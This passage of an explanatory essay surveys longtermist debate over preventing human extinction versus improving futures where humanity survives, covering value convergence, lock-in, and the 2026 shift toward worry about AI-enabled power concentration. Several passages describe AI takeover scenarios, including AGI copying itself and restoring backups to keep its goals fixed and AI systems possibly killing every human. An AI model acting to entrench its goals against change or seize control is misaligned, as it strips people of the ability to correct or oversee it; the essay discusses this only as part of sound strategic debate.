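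Another objection is that uncertainty about whether minds converge under ideal reflection may be more like uncertainty about an unsolved problem in mathematics than about a coin toss. If values don't converge, there may be no other course of events in which they do, and it is unclear how a person should trade off the two possibilities.

The discount may also count the same consideration twice. In the earlier calculation, the no-convergence case contributes only 0.0004 to an expected *F* of about 0.18, because its value is already low. Reducing its weight further would require a separate reason, such as MacAskill's suggestion that less is at stake in that case.

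Even if people should act as if values converge, it doesn't follow that they should concentrate on preventing extinction. When *F* is 0.1, the figure Forethought uses for broad convergence, perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would still add 36 times as much expected value as eliminating the risk of extinction.

### Do changes in values last?

A separate defence of focusing on extinction is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of all other changes eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and moral views change, so even a great reform may make no difference after a million years.

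In Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions are far more likely to fade than the effects of preventing extinction, unless something locks the improvements in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for improving futures in which humanity survives depends on expecting lock-in soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

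An example shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose a reform makes each century 1% better but has a 10% chance of being reversed in every century, so it lasts ten centuries on average. If humanity survives for ten million more centuries, the reform improves the future by one part in 100 million. But if there is a 1% chance that people make the reform permanent, the expected improvement is about one part in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from that small chance of lock-in.

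*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways lock-in could happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, such a system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and restore an earlier version if its goals started to change. Groups could also divide up space permanently if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. They might be, because targets are hard to hit across such enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever an invader wanted.

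Earlier events could matter by shaping these later ones. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty. MacAskill compares this to one billiard ball striking another, and thinks most of the long-term effect of present action will come about this way.

Lock-in may be less complete than it sounds. An AI system that kept the same goals forever would still learn new facts, and these could change how it pursued its goals or even how it understood the concepts people had used to state them. It might also sometimes act at random, which over billions of years could give other groups a chance to escape its control.

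Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee lasting effects either. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, saving it once would add only about five centuries on average. To gain billions of years, humanity must survive a dangerous period and then reach one in which the risk stays very low. Space settlement could reduce the risk this far by spreading people too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. But settlers would take their values and institutions with them, and the same distances could help preserve both.

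*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a belief that only extinction has permanent effects would support maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives, rather than following Bostrom's rule. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority, because the AI systems could carry on the civilisation even if they killed every human.

If people would eventually converge on the same values wherever they started, persuading them now would only get them there sooner. The important task would then be to stop anyone from making permanent decisions too early. If people would not converge, the values they hold when they settle space could affect the future for as long as it lasts.

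MacAskill and Assadi recommend work on both the timing and the content of permanent decisions. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, or require that countries periodically renew treaties on digital minds. Before anyone locks in power, people could also try to spread it more widely and encourage more moral reflection. They would extend concern from existential catastrophes to all "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

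### What people mean by extinction

The 2025 symposium was part of a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive, where "we" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI systems. MacAskill pointed out that under this definition most work on AI safety counts as increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive, because an AI that replaced humanity would count as a survivor.

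He proposed dividing the options into four: making sure there is a future for intelligent life at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making those futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. An AI takeover can lower *S* without counting as extinction in the debate's sense, so someone can put *S* at 0.8 and still think the chance of such extinction is below 1%.

The choice may also depend on whether it is good to create happy people. Michael St Jules, another participant, thinks it is not, but wants things to go well for people who will exist anyway. On his view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people already alive, while improving the futures in which humanity survives could benefit vastly more people. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes which people will exist, so we could not be benefiting particular future individuals.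 St Jules answered that, on some versions of his view, it is still better if happier people exist instead of less happy ones.

People also have reasons to prevent extinction that have nothing to do with the far future. David Manheim noted that almost any form of extinction would kill a great many people alive now. John estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of optimising 1% of the universe would be 100 times as valuable as avoiding extinction. He nevertheless spends more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

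The choice may make less difference in practice than in theory. OscarD thought a more careful transition to superintelligent AI would both lower the risk of extinction and improve the futures in which humanity survives. But someone focused on improving those futures would see work on preventing asteroid impacts as less important and work on the rights of digital minds as more important.

### Why longtermists now focus less on extinction

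In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that a decade earlier, people who wanted to improve the very distant future had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but that by May 2026, many were more worried about a small group using AI to seize extreme power.

Hutchinson gives three reasons that could justify the change. First, AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected, so a takeover by an AI with alien aims seems less likely. Second, AI has improved quickly but without sudden jumps, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it but may not give governments time to adapt. Third, she thinks US institutions are in a worse state than people expected, with a federal government that is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

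Hutchinson also lists causes that would not justify giving more priority to risks other than extinction. Conflicts at AI companies have made the danger of power-hungry people more vivid, even if it is no greater than people should have expected. Concentrated power is also a more popular concern than extinction, so people who want allies have an incentive to emphasise it. She gives these other risks somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the crowd.

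Her main doubt is about wash-out. AGI could help a dictator stay in power by making the dictator immortal, but it would also bring a great deal of new technology, which has often upset the balance of power. She also questions her own intuition, because experience of today's world may be a poor guide to what people could make permanent after superintelligent AI. When OscarD suggested that the first settlement of other galaxies would probably lock in the settlers' values, she replied that faster probes launched later might overtake the first ones.

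In the comments, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 that stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He added that the second figure would be lower if it covered only events with predictable effects, but not low enough to change his conclusion.

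The priority depends on how much value is at risk as well as on these probabilities, because extinction would destroy all the value of the future while the other events might change little of it. A 1% chance of losing all the value has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing 2% of it. MacAskill's comparison therefore supports his view only if the typical other event would change the value of the future by more than about 2%, or if people can influence such events much more easily than they can prevent extinction.

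His figure for extinction is low partly because he expects that AI systems would settle space if they took control. He also thinks that humans would probably survive a takeover, and puts the chance that the species would then continue past 2100 at more than 50%, perhaps 80% or more. Supporting present-day civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a slight wish among a few AI systems to keep some humans alive could be enough. Other commenters were less confident. One argued that extinction is the most likely result of losing control, and another asked whether he had accounted for "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

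MacAskill also thinks part of the shift corrects an imbalance. He estimates that people concerned with AI risk still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of power. If progress rises with the logarithm of effort and the two problems are otherwise alike, an extra person would do 10 to 100 times as much good working on preventing concentrations of power as on AI safety.

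MacAskill offered some evidence that priorities have changed. At a summit on existential security in February 2026, he asked participants where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit's participants.

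Ben Millwood offered a simpler explanation. He started with the idea that an all-powerful AI might kill everyone, and found more ways for the future to go wrong as he studied the subject. Other longtermists may have done the same, and this could have changed their priorities even if their beliefs about whether values converge stayed the same.
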